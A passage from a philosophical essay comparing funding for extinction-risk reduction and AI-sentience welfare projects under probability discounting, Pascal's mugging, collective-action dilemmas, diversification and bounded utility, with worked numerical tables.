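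The fifth step depends on the starting probability. Given the Digital Consciousness Model's evidence about 2024 language models, someone who began at 1 percent would end at about 0.4 percent, above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, but someone who began at 0.1 percent would end at about 0.04 percent, below it. The model's result for the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, 0.6 percent, is also above the threshold, so if we took it at face value, we would have owed ELIZA moral consideration. It seems more sensible to conclude that the model's generous starting point of one in six inflates its lowest results, and that the threshold is hard to use with estimates this rough.

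A broader objection is that caution can support either choice. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), a review of three books on the moral status of animals and AI, gives the example of fishing. Weak evidence that fish feel pain is a reason for a ban if we most want to avoid hurting fish, but we should wait for stronger evidence if we most want to avoid harming people who catch and eat fish, or restricting their freedom. We face the same choice with AI, since protecting machines that feel nothing would burden humans. Sebo and Long can accept this, because they conclude only that AI systems should get some consideration, and leave open how much. One might multiply an AI system's interests by the probability that it is conscious or, more cautiously, assume that any non-negligible harm will happen.

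However, even a small weight can be decisive when the numbers are large. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10^19 insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they would have as much capacity as 10 trillion humans, over a thousand times the world's population. Trillions of AI systems could similarly outweigh humanity. One reviewer is tempted to accept that humans deserve much less priority than they usually get, while the other would rather revise any principle with that result. A probability threshold does not settle their disagreement, because it does not limit how much numbers count once a group of beings is above it.

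### The event, the difference or the scenario

So far, we have compared the threshold with the probability that a project makes a difference. We could instead compare it with the probability of the event we fear, or of one particular way it might happen. The last row of this table divides each event into a million equally likely scenarios.

| Probability we compare with the threshold | Extinction project | Sentience project |
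|---|---|---|
| The event: extinction, or AI systems that can suffer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The difference that the project makes | 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| One detailed scenario | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, we keep both projects if we use the first row, only the sentience project if we use the second, and neither if we use the third.

If we apply tail discounting to everything that might happen, and not just to a project's gains, we are in effect using the probability of the event. Without the extinction project, there is a 10 percent chance of no human future and a 90 percent chance of 10^16 lives. Cutting a hundred-thousandth of the probability from each end leaves both chances nearly unchanged. The project still shifts a millionth of the probability from extinction to survival, so it keeps its value of about 10^10 lives.

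Kosonen thinks that this holds even if extinction is very unlikely. According to *Summary*, a forum post on her chapter about the far future, she argues that extinction is probably not in either tail, because some futures would be better than extinction, others would be worse (such as those filled with suffering), and both kinds are likely enough to count. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural extinction risk this century is below Sebo and Long's threshold, but if Kosonen is right, a tail discounter who used that threshold could not ignore the risk.

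Barrett instead favours discounting small probabilities of making a large difference, whatever would have happened anyway, to avoid a problem with tail discounting. Suppose that one charity will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another will fund research with a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives. A tail discounter chooses the first. Now add a 1 percent chance that 10^27 happy lives will exist whatever the donor does. An outcome that good is no longer in the tail, so the tail discounter has to count the research's tiny contribution to its probability and switch to the research.

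The extinction project resembles this research because humanity will probably have its long future even without the project. A person who adopts Barrett's version to avoid funding the research must also give up the extinction project if their threshold is above one in a million. Barrett's version also has a drawback, since according to Kosonen this kind of rule must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

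Whether to use the probability of the event or the probability of making a difference does not matter to a company that runs the AI systems, but it matters a great deal to a donor who supports a law to protect them and has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing any suffering. If such a donor counts AI suffering as a 10 percent risk but extinction as a one-in-a-million chance, they are using the probability of the event for AI suffering and the probability of making a difference for extinction.

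Splitting risks into detailed enough scenarios would make almost every risk negligible. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a drive to the shops with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. If we considered the chance of an accident in each inch of the journey separately, we would never have a reason to wear a seat belt. We could likewise divide extinction by the week in which it begins, or AI sentience by the exact mechanism that produces it.

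Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by how good they are, so that all accidents with equally bad results count as one outcome. This fails when every outcome has a slightly different value, as when a dart can land on any of infinitely many points, each with a different prize. Stochastic and tail discounting handle most such cases better because they use the probability of doing at least, or at most, a certain amount of good. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining only outcomes of similar size, but notes that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last.

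### Multiplying the doubts

The sentience project's probability of 0.1 leaves out several doubts raised earlier in the report. Including them, with invented numbers, can lower that probability below a threshold for ignoring small probabilities. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Probability that all conditions so far hold |
|---|---|---|
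| The systems have a suitable architecture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Systems with that architecture can feel | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Their experiences are bad | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Identical copies count separately | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Their suffering matters as much as human suffering | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| The project prevents the suffering | 0.05 | 0.000005 |

Every probability in the middle column is far above 1 in 100,000, but their product is 1 in 200,000. Sebo and Long accept this kind of multiplication. If a being has a 1 in 40 chance of moral standing, and an act has a 1 in 40 chance of harming it if it has standing, the chance of a morally important harm is 1 in 1,600. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, we should still give the being consideration, but we may ignore the effect of that act.

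The extinction project can be treated the same way. Suppose humanity, if it survives the present danger, has a 1 percent chance of lasting long enough for 10^16 lives, and suppose a credence of 0.05 that the absence of happy people is a loss. The project's one-in-a-million chance of preventing a loss of that size then becomes 1 in 2 billion, which is below even a threshold of one in a billion.

If some of these conditions fail, the probability of doing good should not fall to zero. If an AI system's suffering matters a hundredth as much as a human's, the sentience project still does a hundredth as much good. If only people already alive count, the extinction project still saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Stochastic discounting allows for this, since we count the smaller benefit whenever the chance of getting at least that much is above the threshold. Under naive discounting, we can miss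 that benefit if we split it into many improbable outcomes. With either method, someone who lists six doubts about AI sentience and two about extinction will tend to find the sentience project more negligible, even if they know equally little about both.

### Problems for any threshold

The technical objections to probability discounting apply equally to factual and philosophical doubts. The simplest is that any threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 1 in 100,000, for example, would count that probability in full and ignore a slightly smaller one. Barrett again answers that the boundary is vague. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* prefers a smooth function that gradually reduces the weight of smaller probabilities to zero. Under both answers, the sentience project keeps its full weight, but the extinction project may not. If the boundary lies vaguely somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion,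 the extinction project's one-in-a-million chance is a borderline case. If that chance loses even a tenth of its weight under a smooth function, the sentience project comes out ahead, because the two projects began with equal expected values.

Another objection is that naive discounting violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some. Critics including the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs have raised problems of this kind. For example, after naive discounting, a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning $1 million looks only as good as no ticket. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable situations become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one.

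Using ordinary expected value to break ties makes the free ticket better, but Kosonen shows that naive discounting still violates dominance in other cases. The gambles below are an example, with a threshold of 3 percent.

| | 49 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent | 49 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and sometimes better. But naive discounting drops the $100 prize from both and scales up the remaining probabilities, which makes A worth $5.05 and B worth $5. With stochastic discounting, each has a 51 percent chance of paying at least $10 and is worth $5.10, and the tie-breaker correctly favours B. Tail discounting also gives a tie, and the tie-breaker again favours B.

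Tie-breakers do not help when the better option costs more. Suppose two versions of the extinction project have chances of success of one in a million and one in a billion, and the first costs a dollar more. A person who treats both chances as zero will choose the cheaper one. The same would happen with two ways of helping AI systems that very probably cannot suffer.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that discounters can also lose money through a series of choices. Suppose the threshold is 2 percent. In an example from her thesis, you have a 98 percent chance of receiving $1. Otherwise, you get either nothing or a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million. If the 98 percent chance failed, you would choose nothing over the coin toss. In advance, though, the chance of losing $1 million is only 1 percent, so you ignore it and prefer the package with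 the coin toss, because it raises your chance of winning $1 from 98 to 99 percent.

Now suppose you hold the package with the coin toss, but may swap the toss for nothing if the 2 percent event occurs. In advance, you don't want to swap, but you know you would if the event occurred. You will therefore pay a small fee to remove the choice, which leaves you with the same package minus the fee. You could avoid the fee by sticking to a plan not to swap. But if the event occurred, you would then have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million when you could lose nothing, which Kosonen considers unreasonable.

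The underlying problem is that new evidence can turn a negligible risk into a serious one. This could easily happen with AI. A company that gives a planned system a 1 in 200,000 chance of being able to suffer might ignore that chance and sign a contract that bars it from changing the system later. If research then raised the chance to 1 in 100, the company would regret a commitment it had earlier thought worth paying for.

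Some versions of discounting also produce circular preferences. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is again 2 percent. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, option B always pays $10, and option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise. Suppose we compare the options two at a time and ignore any situation with a probability below the threshold.

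- A beats B, because its 2 percent chance of $1,000 just reaches the threshold and is worth $20.
- B beats C, because we ignore the 1 percent chance of $1,000, and $10 is more than $1.
- C beats A, because the options differ in how they pay on 1 and on 2, so we treat these as two situations of 1 percent each and ignore both. C then pays $1 and A pays nothing.

Comparing all three options at once avoids circular preferences, but the ranking of two options can then depend on whether a third is available. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for choosing which improbable outcomes to ignore leads either to circular preferences or to the fanatical verdicts that discounting was meant to prevent, even if the threshold varies with the context.

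Defenders of discounting can reply, as Barrett does, that fanatics face paradoxes of their own. That is a fair reply to fanatics, but it does not give us a version of discounting we can trust in difficult cases. Discounting is most convincing for probabilities like the mugger's, which nearly everyone wants to ignore. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is a difficult case, while a one-in-ten credence in AI suffering is too high to discount.

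### Is either cause a Pascal's mugging?

Critics of both causes sometimes compare them to Pascal's mugging. The comparison is wrong if it refers to the probability of the events, because published estimates for existential risk from AI and for AI consciousness are vastly higher than the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise. A person who accepts this defence of work on existential risk should not dismiss AI welfare as a mugging merely because sentient machines seem improbable.

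A better version of the charge concerns the difference that one act makes, or the chance that the future will contain an astronomical number of lives. In an example from *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the future will hold 10^24 people and $4,000 can save one life today. Expected value theory then favours spending the $4,000 on any project that lowers existential risk by more than 1 in 10^24. The essay accepts that a billion dollars of AI safety work might reduce the risk by about 1 in 100,000, which it does not consider negligible. But the charge would have force if the best projects were already fully funded and the next researcher had a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing a catastrophe. In that case, the essay would recommend saving lives today.

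Efforts to help possible minds can also depend on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. Rethink Priorities asks whether we should try to help bacteria or rocks on the small chance that everything is conscious. There are so many of them that even a tiny credence in their consciousness could outweigh all human interests. A donor who rejects the researcher with a 1 in 10^20 chance as a Pascal's mugging should also reject an appeal based on a 1 in 10^20 credence that rocks can suffer, and a donor who accepts one has no obvious reason to reject the other.

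The two stakes may differ in one relevant way. Rethink Priorities reports that the philosopher Richard Chappell distinguishes small chances within a model of the world that we accept from doubts about whether the model is true. A missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting an asteroid is at least the kind of thing that can deflect one. With the mugger, we are almost certain that paying him cannot achieve anything, and Chappell thinks we may ignore the possibility that the world is one where it can. By this standard, the altered sentience project looks more like the mugging than the extinction project does, because if machines of that design cannot feel, nothing we do for them will help.

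But this does not separate philosophical from empirical doubt. Whether the mugger has magical powers is an empirical question, and so is whether a particular safety technique could ever control an advanced AI. If the extinction project has a one-in-a-million chance because we doubt its method can work at all, it is in the same position as the altered sentience project.

The two causes also differ from the mugging in how probability relates to the stakes. The mugger can name any number he likes, so the more he promises, the less we should believe him. But whether an AI system can suffer does not depend on how many copies of it a company runs, and the chance of preventing a particular catastrophe does not depend on how many people might live afterwards. We should still be much more suspicious of the claim that 10^52 people will live afterwards than of the claim that 10^16 will.

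Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St Petersburg paradox, and offer a "many muggers" solution that is consistent with classical decision theory. Monton makes the related point that someone who hands over their wallet might miss a larger offer from a second mugger. A very unlikely outcome usually has competing outcomes that are about as likely, and we can get almost any answer by choosing which to count. A donor who counts a 1 in 10^20 chance that a researcher saves humanity should also count the chance that the research speeds up a dangerous technology. Someone who changes how an AI system is trained because they have a similarly tiny credence that this will spare it pain should also count the chance that the change causes it pain.

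## What changes when many people make the same bet?

Someone who ignores small probabilities will not fund the extinction project, which has only a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference. If everyone reasons this way, nobody will fund such projects, even when enough of them together would probably prevent a catastrophe. For AI sentience, however, funding more projects cannot change whether the systems can feel.

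### A billion missiles

Rethink Priorities describes an example from Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. People could build a billion missiles, each at a moderate cost and each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. If everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, each person sees a definite cost and no benefit, so nobody builds one. If people launched all billion missiles, the probability that at least one would deflect the asteroid would be about 63 percent, because the chance that they all miss is (1 − 10^-9)^(10^9), or about 37 percent. With five billion missiles, the probability of success would be over 99 percent.

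Kosonen uses a similar case and calls it an "Each-We Dilemma", a term from Parfit. In such a dilemma, each person does better by a theory's standards, but the group does worse by those same standards. Many conflicts between individual and group interests come from selfishness, but here the people with the missiles all want to save humanity. They all accept the same theory, yet they let the asteroid hit.

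People who ignore unlikely events, rather than unlikely differences their choices could make, can still collectively fail to prevent a likely disaster. Kosonen imagines many asteroids, each very unlikely to hit the Earth, although at least one probably will. Each defence system can target only one asteroid, and its operator ignores that asteroid because it is so unlikely to hit.

Voting raises the same problem. One vote has only a tiny chance of deciding a national election, but some philosophers argue that it is still worth casting because the result affects millions of people. Anyone who treats that chance as zero needs another reason to vote. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that most people are glad somebody is working on the threat of "planet killer" asteroids, even though the chance of one hitting the Earth is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million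 per century. The essay leaves open whether different rules might apply to a probability like 10^-60.

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) challenges the claim that discounting tiny probabilities undermines longtermism, the view that the far future matters most. On cautious assumptions, Kosonen calculates that a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, while a billion dollars lowers it by 1 in 100,000. She considers the second reduction large enough to count, but that depends on the threshold, and Buffon's would exclude it.

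### 100,000 copies of each project

Suppose that 100,000 donors each fund a copy of the extinction project, that another 100,000 each fund a copy of the sentience project, and that the reductions in extinction risk add up.

| | 100,000 extinction projects | 100,000 sentience projects |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | 10^16 lives | 10^16 units of suffering |
| Probability of making the difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |
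| Expected value | 10^15 | 10^15 |

Every extinction project protects the same 10^16 lives, so adding projects raises the probability of success but not the amount at stake. Each sentience project helps a different 10^11 systems, but all the systems have the same design, so adding projects raises only the amount at stake. With 100,000 projects of each kind, the two efforts become the same gamble. A rule that depends only on amounts and probabilities must then treat them equally, even if it treated the single projects very differently.

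A much smaller group may be enough to reach a threshold. Ten extinction projects have a combined chance of 1 in 100,000, and a thousand have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000, the threshold that Sebo and Long use.

Assuming that the reductions add up is generous to the existential risk projects, because 100,000 of them would then remove the entire 10 percent risk. Later projects would probably achieve less than earlier ones. If each project instead removed 1 in 100,000 of the remaining risk, together they would cut the risk from 10 percent to about 3.7 percent. Their combined chance of preventing an existential catastrophe would be about 6.3 percent, and the sentience projects would have about 1.6 times the expected value of the existential risk projects. Work on AI welfare could also have diminishing returns, but the example assumes that each project helps as many AI systems as the last.

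### Shared and separate doubts

The missiles are effective together because their chances of success are independent. Kosonen contrasts this with a vast number of people who all meet Pascal's mugger. Even if everyone pays, the chance that anyone receives the reward remains tiny, because every reward depends on whether the mugger has magical powers.

The altered sentience project, with its one-in-a-million credence that systems of a certain design can feel, is like the mugging in this respect. A single copy matches the extinction project, but 100,000 copies still have only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing any suffering, now with 10^21 units at stake. If we ignore combined efforts with probabilities below 1 in 100,000, we keep the extinction projects and ignore the altered sentience projects, although both sets have an expected value of 10^15.

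The rule does treat the two causes differently, but the difference comes from how projects succeed or fail together, and empirical doubts can also be shared across projects. If all the missiles had the same design and we doubted it could hit anything, firing a billion might be hardly better than firing one. Work on AI safety may have a similar weakness. A thousand teams that rely on the same mistaken idea about how to control advanced AI will all fail, even if they are funded independently.

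Doubts about sentience can also be independent of one another. Ben, in the earlier example, is certain that a global workspace is enough for sentience but gives only a 0.1 chance that a particular company's systems have one. Suppose that 100 companies design their systems independently, and Ben gives each the same chance. He should expect about ten of them to have built sentient systems and can be almost certain that at least one has. Ana knows that all 100 companies use the same design and doubts whether systems with that design can be sentient, so she still gives only a 0.1 chance that any of them are.

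Most real projects involve both empirical and philosophical uncertainty. In the earlier example of a campaign for a law protecting AI systems, one donation had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing suffering. More donors can make the law almost certain to pass, which raises that chance to nearly 0.1. They can't raise it further, because the credence that the systems can feel is only 0.1.

### Do gains and losses even out?

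One argument for maximising expected value is that gains and losses even out in the long run. As the number of independent bets of the same kind grows, the average result becomes more likely to be close to the expected value of a single bet. Someone who always maximises expected value will therefore almost certainly do best overall.

Rethink Priorities illustrates the argument with a choice between a sure gain of 990 and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1 million and a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing 10. The gamble's expected value is slightly higher, at 990.01. The gamble makes sense for someone who can play millions of times, since the occasional wins will make up for the losses, but someone who can play only once will almost certainly lose 10.

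Kosonen shows that repeatedly taking a bet with positive expected value does not always make a good outcome likely. In her retelling of Pascal's mugging, Satan offers to flip a coin every 50 years. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for the next 50 years. Even if people accept 20 million times, the chance that the coin ever lands heads is one in a googolplex, a number with too many zeros to write down. Each offer has a positive expected value because the prize is so large, but people who accept them all will almost certainly suffer for a billion years, so a policy of refusing will almost certainly turn out best.

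The sentience project fails the long-run test because every copy of it depends on whether the same kind of system is sentient. If a foundation funds 1,000 unrelated medical trials, each with a 10 percent chance of success, about 100 will succeed, very probably between 80 and 120. If it funds 1,000 sentience projects for systems of the same design, either all of them will prevent suffering or none will. The average suffering prevented per project will be either 10^11 units or zero, neither of which is close to the expected value of 10^10.

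Extinction fails the test too, because humanity has only one future to save. If the 100,000 extinction projects make the difference between survival and extinction, they save 10^16 lives, or 10^11 lives per project; otherwise they save nobody. The sentience projects have the same two possible averages, with the same probabilities. Humanity also can't make up for a loss in a later century, because extinction ends the series of bets.

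The two causes would differ more in a universe with many inhabited planets. Kosonen imagines asteroids heading towards many planets, each with one defence system that has a tiny chance of success. If enough planets try, at least one will probably survive. Bets on survival could therefore even out across the universe, although this would not help the planets that were hit. If realists about consciousness are right, bets on whether computers of a given design can feel could not even out in this way, because the answer would be the same on every planet.

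A defender of the long-run argument could count all the bets that different people make. In a passage that Kosonen quotes, Wilkinson suggests that if countless people maximise expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed. Kosonen replies that this requires the bets to be sufficiently independent. They also need to be roughly similar in size. If a donor makes 99 bets with up to 1,000 lives at stake and one with 10^16, the total depends almost entirely on the largest bet, however well the others average out.

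The long-run argument is therefore a good reason for a hospital or an insurance company to use expected value, but a weak reason to use it when choosing between the extinction project and the sentience project. Other arguments for expected value, based on rules for consistent preferences, do not depend on a long run.

### Spreading the money

A donor who dislikes depending on a single doubtful claim could spread their money over several. Suppose they think shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms each have a 10 percent chance of being sentient. If the five possibilities are independent, the probability that at least one of these animals is sentient is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If either all five are sentient or none are, that probability is still 10 percent.

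The right figure depends partly on how sentience evolved. If it evolved separately in different lineages, the five cases could be largely independent. If it is hard to evolve and descendants tend to keep it, the answer is more likely to be the same for all five. A strong connection would make spreading the money less useful. It would also make research more useful, because we could learn something about silkworms from good evidence about shrimp.

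We can similarly spread money across AI architectures. One project might help systems with a global workspace, another might help robots that must maintain their own bodies, and a third might help systems whose hardware copies the physical structure of a brain. These systems are candidates for consciousness under different theories, so one project could succeed even if another fails.

Suppose a donor has enough money to help 10^11 systems and divides it equally among five architectures, with a credence of 0.1 for each that systems built on it can feel. The table shows how the chance of helping any sentient system depends on how the doubts about the five architectures are related.

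| How the doubts are connected | Chance that at least one architecture can feel |
|---|---|
| All five can feel or none can | 0.1 |
| There is a 0.5 chance that any computer can feel, and then each architecture has an independent 0.2 chance | 0.34 |
| The five possibilities are independent | 0.41 |
| At most one of the five can feel | 0.5 |

The last row describes rival theories that each favour a different architecture. At most one can be true, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their individual probabilities. Disagreement among theories makes any single bet on AI sentience uncertain, but it is also a reason to expect that one of several bets will succeed.

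The second row is probably more realistic, because some doubts apply to every computer. If only living tissue can feel, all five projects fail. In that example, adding more architectures could never raise the chance of success above 0.5. The choice of architectures is also limited to the systems that people build, so if most companies use similar designs, there is little to spread the money over.

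The expected value is 10^10 in every row. Spreading the money reduces the chance of achieving nothing, but also makes it less likely that all the money helps sentient systems. Spreading it is better only for someone who cares about more than expected value, such as a donor who especially wants to make a difference.

### One act or the whole effort?

People who ignore small probabilities could avoid letting the asteroid hit by considering whether everyone together has a good enough chance of making a difference, which Kosonen calls "Collective Difference-Making". In one version, people choose a threshold so low that such cases do not arise. Monton's threshold would be low enough in the missile case. In the other version, people keep a higher threshold but apply it to everyone's choices together, as if one person faced them all in turn.

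Kosonen argues that longtermism survives either way. If people should consider their combined effort, they should not ignore existential risk, because together they have a reasonable chance of reducing it. If they should consider only their individual efforts, discounting implies that they should let the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject discounting. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about this work, she calls the claim that individuals make no difference the strongest of the three objections she considers, but gives the same reply.

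This is a strong argument against using a high threshold for single acts. It is harder to explain why the combined chance that a billion missiles succeed should matter to someone who controls only one. A commenter on *Summary* objects that a utilitarian should compare the options they have, and "everyone fires" is not one of them.

Kosonen considers several answers. A group might have a reason to act that gives each member a reason to do their part. Or people might follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that a vote can help elect a candidate even if it does not change the result, as long as the outcome is still open and depends on whether enough people vote. Kosonen notes that it is unclear whether Nefsky would extend this argument to the asteroid case, where each missile has its own small chance of succeeding whatever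 the others do.

Another answer is evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the act that would give them the best expectations about the world, given that they chose it. If other donors think as I do, my decision to give is evidence that they will give too, so I should consider what we would all achieve. This reasoning works only if the others are similar enough to me. It also doesn't reduce the doubt, shared by all sentience projects, about whether computers can feel, because my donation isn't evidence that they can.

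In practice, we would also have to decide whose choices to include, and Kosonen asks about children, animals, aliens and AI systems. If we leave out a group, we might end up in an Each-We Dilemma with it. If we include everyone who might exist anywhere, we may never be able to ignore a small probability. And we rarely know how many other people face similar choices.

In the missile case, Collective Difference-Making also implies that a person should fire if enough others face the same choice but not if they are alone. This is odd because a single missile is more likely to save the Earth when nobody else fires. Its chance of making the difference is then 1 in a billion, compared with about 0.37 in a billion when a billion others fire, because one of the others will probably hit the asteroid anyway.

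It may be better to ask why the probability is small than to count how many people will actually join in. If it is small because one person can do only a little, and similar efforts by others would raise it, we should not ignore it. If it is small because all such efforts depend on the same very unlikely claim, we can still ignore it when it falls below a threshold. Under this approach, a lone person would fire their missile if the expected benefit justified it, but would not pay the mugger.

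Under this approach, the original projects again have equal expected values of 10^10, because the shared doubt about the sentience project leaves a 1 in 10 chance, and the extinction project's probability is small mostly because its contribution is small. The approach is less favourable to the altered sentience project, or to an extinction project whose method almost certainly cannot work. A donor who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 would still ignore both.

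## Does putting a ceiling on value hit both stakes equally?

A ceiling on value limits how much a stake can count, however large it is, but does not change its probability. A tiny chance of even the largest stake therefore cannot count for much. In the running example, a ceiling usually reduces the value of the extinction project far more than that of the sentience project, because 10^16 lives is a much larger stake than 10^11 units of suffering. But the ranking can change depending on what we cap and how much happiness or suffering the world already contains.

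### Three things to cap

There are two ways to justify bounded utility, with its fixed upper and lower limits, and a related method caps something else.

One way to put a ceiling on value is to cap the total value of the world. Each extra happy life then adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) repeats Monton's objection that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each added orphan's well-being matters just as much as the others'.

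Another way is to cap the weight that value has in a person's decisions. Every orphan then adds the same value, but the person is so averse to risk that value beyond a certain point hardly affects their choices. Standard expected utility theory represents risk aversion with a curve that converts value into utility and flattens as value grows. A person with such a curve would rather save 10 lives for certain than toss a coin between saving 9 and saving 11. If the curve flattens quickly enough, utility has a ceiling.

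The related method of statistical normalisation rescales moral theories to cap the influence of each, so that none gains more by treating a decision as enormously important.

Decision theorists have a reason to bound utility that is separate from Pascal's mugging. Continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory, requires that for any three options ranked best, middle and worst, getting the middle one for certain is better than a gamble with a small enough chance of the best and otherwise the worst. Kosonen explains that unbounded utility violates this axiom, because we can then construct a St Petersburg gamble with infinite expected utility, and any chance of playing it, however small, beats the middle option. Bounded utility is therefore the orthodox view in decision theory, though she finds its ethical consequences troubling.

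### How a cap reverses a choice

Baker gives an example with two moral theories. The numbers represent choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for choosing an option according to a theory.

| | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | Fanatical theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected value without a cap | Expected value with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Option B | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

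Without a cap, option B beats option A 15 to 10, although the agent is almost certain that A is better. The fanatical theory contributes 10 of B's 15 (0.00001 × 1,000,000).

Baker then converts each number x into 100 × tanh(x/100). Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that stays close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. This turns 10 into 9.97 and leaves 5 almost unchanged, but reduces 1,000,000 to 100. The fanatical theory now adds only a thousandth of a point to B, so A scores higher, at 9.97 to about 5. The arithmetic would be the same if the two columns stood for possible states of the world instead of moral theories.

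### The two projects under a cap

Let v be the value that a project in the running example secures if it makes the difference. The same function gives it a utility of U(v) = K × tanh(v/K), where K is the ceiling. With K = 10^12, the extinction project's 10^16 lives count as 10^12, and its expected value falls from 10^10 to 0.000001 × 10^12 = 10^6. The sentience project's 10^11 units are well below the ceiling and count almost in full, so its expected value stays near 10^10.

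| Ceiling (K) | Extinction project | Sentience project |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| 10^14 | 10^8 | 10^10 |
| 10^12 | 10^6 | 10^10 |
| 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^9 |

A very high ceiling changes nothing. As we lower it, the extinction project loses value first. At 10^10, both stakes are above the ceiling, so only their probabilities matter. The sentience project is then worth 100,000 times as much as the extinction project, because its probability is higher by that factor.

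A ceiling has the same effect whether the doubt is empirical or philosophical. With K = 10^12, the altered sentience project, which rests on a one-in-a-million credence that 10^16 systems can feel, falls to an expected value of 10^6, just as the extinction project does. Under this ceiling, it also hardly matters whether humanity's future holds 10^16 biological lives or 10^52 lives that are mostly digital. If background risk lowers the number of lives at stake to 10^10, as Thorstad suggests it could, the expected value of the extinction project falls by a factor of a million without the ceiling but by a factor of only 100 with it.

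With 100,000 copies of each project, the two efforts are the same gamble, so the ceiling affects them equally. The 10^16 lives or units at stake count as 10^12, and a 0.1 probability of securing them is worth 10^11. That is 100,000 times the capped value of a single extinction project but only about ten times that of a single sentience project, because each extra sentience project adds to a stake that soon reaches the ceiling. A foundation that funded projects one at a time would start with sentience projects, but after about 53 of them it would do better, by its own measure, to fund an extinction project.

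A ceiling also avoids the failure of the billion missiles. A missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the eight billion people now alive is still worth about 8 lives, so people who use the ceiling will build it if the cost is moderate, without needing to know what anyone else is doing.

However, a ceiling high enough to leave room for large stakes may not protect Pascal. Suppose a life contains 80 happy years. At Pascal's credence of 10^-16, a promise worth the full 10^12 lives has an expected value of one ten-thousandth of a life, or about three happy days. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he should hand it over. To refuse every offer, he needs a ceiling below about 3 × 10^11 lives. Kosonen notes that a person with bounded utility would always pay some amount, and that a mugger who keeps repeating the same offer might still take everything.

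### How much value is there already?

So far, we have applied the ceiling to the value each project secures. A ceiling on the value of the world instead applies to everything in it, including what no project can change. We can recalculate both projects using a ceiling on the world's value, with K = 10^12, assuming the AI systems will exist whether or not humanity survives.

| What the ceiling applies to | Extinction project | Sentience project |
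|---|---|---|
| The value that the project secures | 10^6 | 10^10 |
| The total value of the future | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| The total, including 10^13 happy lives in the past | 0.004 | 9 |
| The total, including 10^13 units of suffering in the past | 2 × 10^6 | 7 |

The sentience project loses nine-tenths of its value in the second row. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving and having 10^16 happy lives, and in that case the world's utility is so close to the ceiling that the suffering of 10^11 AI systems barely lowers it. Nearly all of the project's remaining value comes from the possibility that humanity dies out.

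In the third row, past happy lives have already brought the world's value close to the ceiling, so neither project can add much. The projects are the same in the last row, but past suffering has brought the world's value close to the lower limit. Sparing the AI systems then makes almost no difference, while humanity's survival would raise the world's value from the bottom of the scale to the top, so the extinction project is worth far more.

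Dependence on the past is one of the main objections to bounded utility, and it means a careful donor might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. According to Wilkinson, this dependence makes the problem he raises about ancient Egypt more severe, because the better choice can depend on what actually happened there and not just on the donor's uncertainty about it.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that if we could greatly improve hundreds of millions of lives by reducing poverty, it would be implausible to call this trivial just because many wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. They also describe a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was happy but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. They compare a policy that would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past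 was good with one that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If utility is bounded, the second policy may be better, because only a world with a terrible past leaves much room for improvement. Bounded utility can therefore favour long shots, even though it was supposed to discourage them.

Some goods are plausibly more worth creating where they are scarce, as a defender might reply. A tenth great opera house, for example, may add less to a city than the first. This is much less plausible for pain, because an AI system's suffering is no easier to bear if a billion happy people lived before it.

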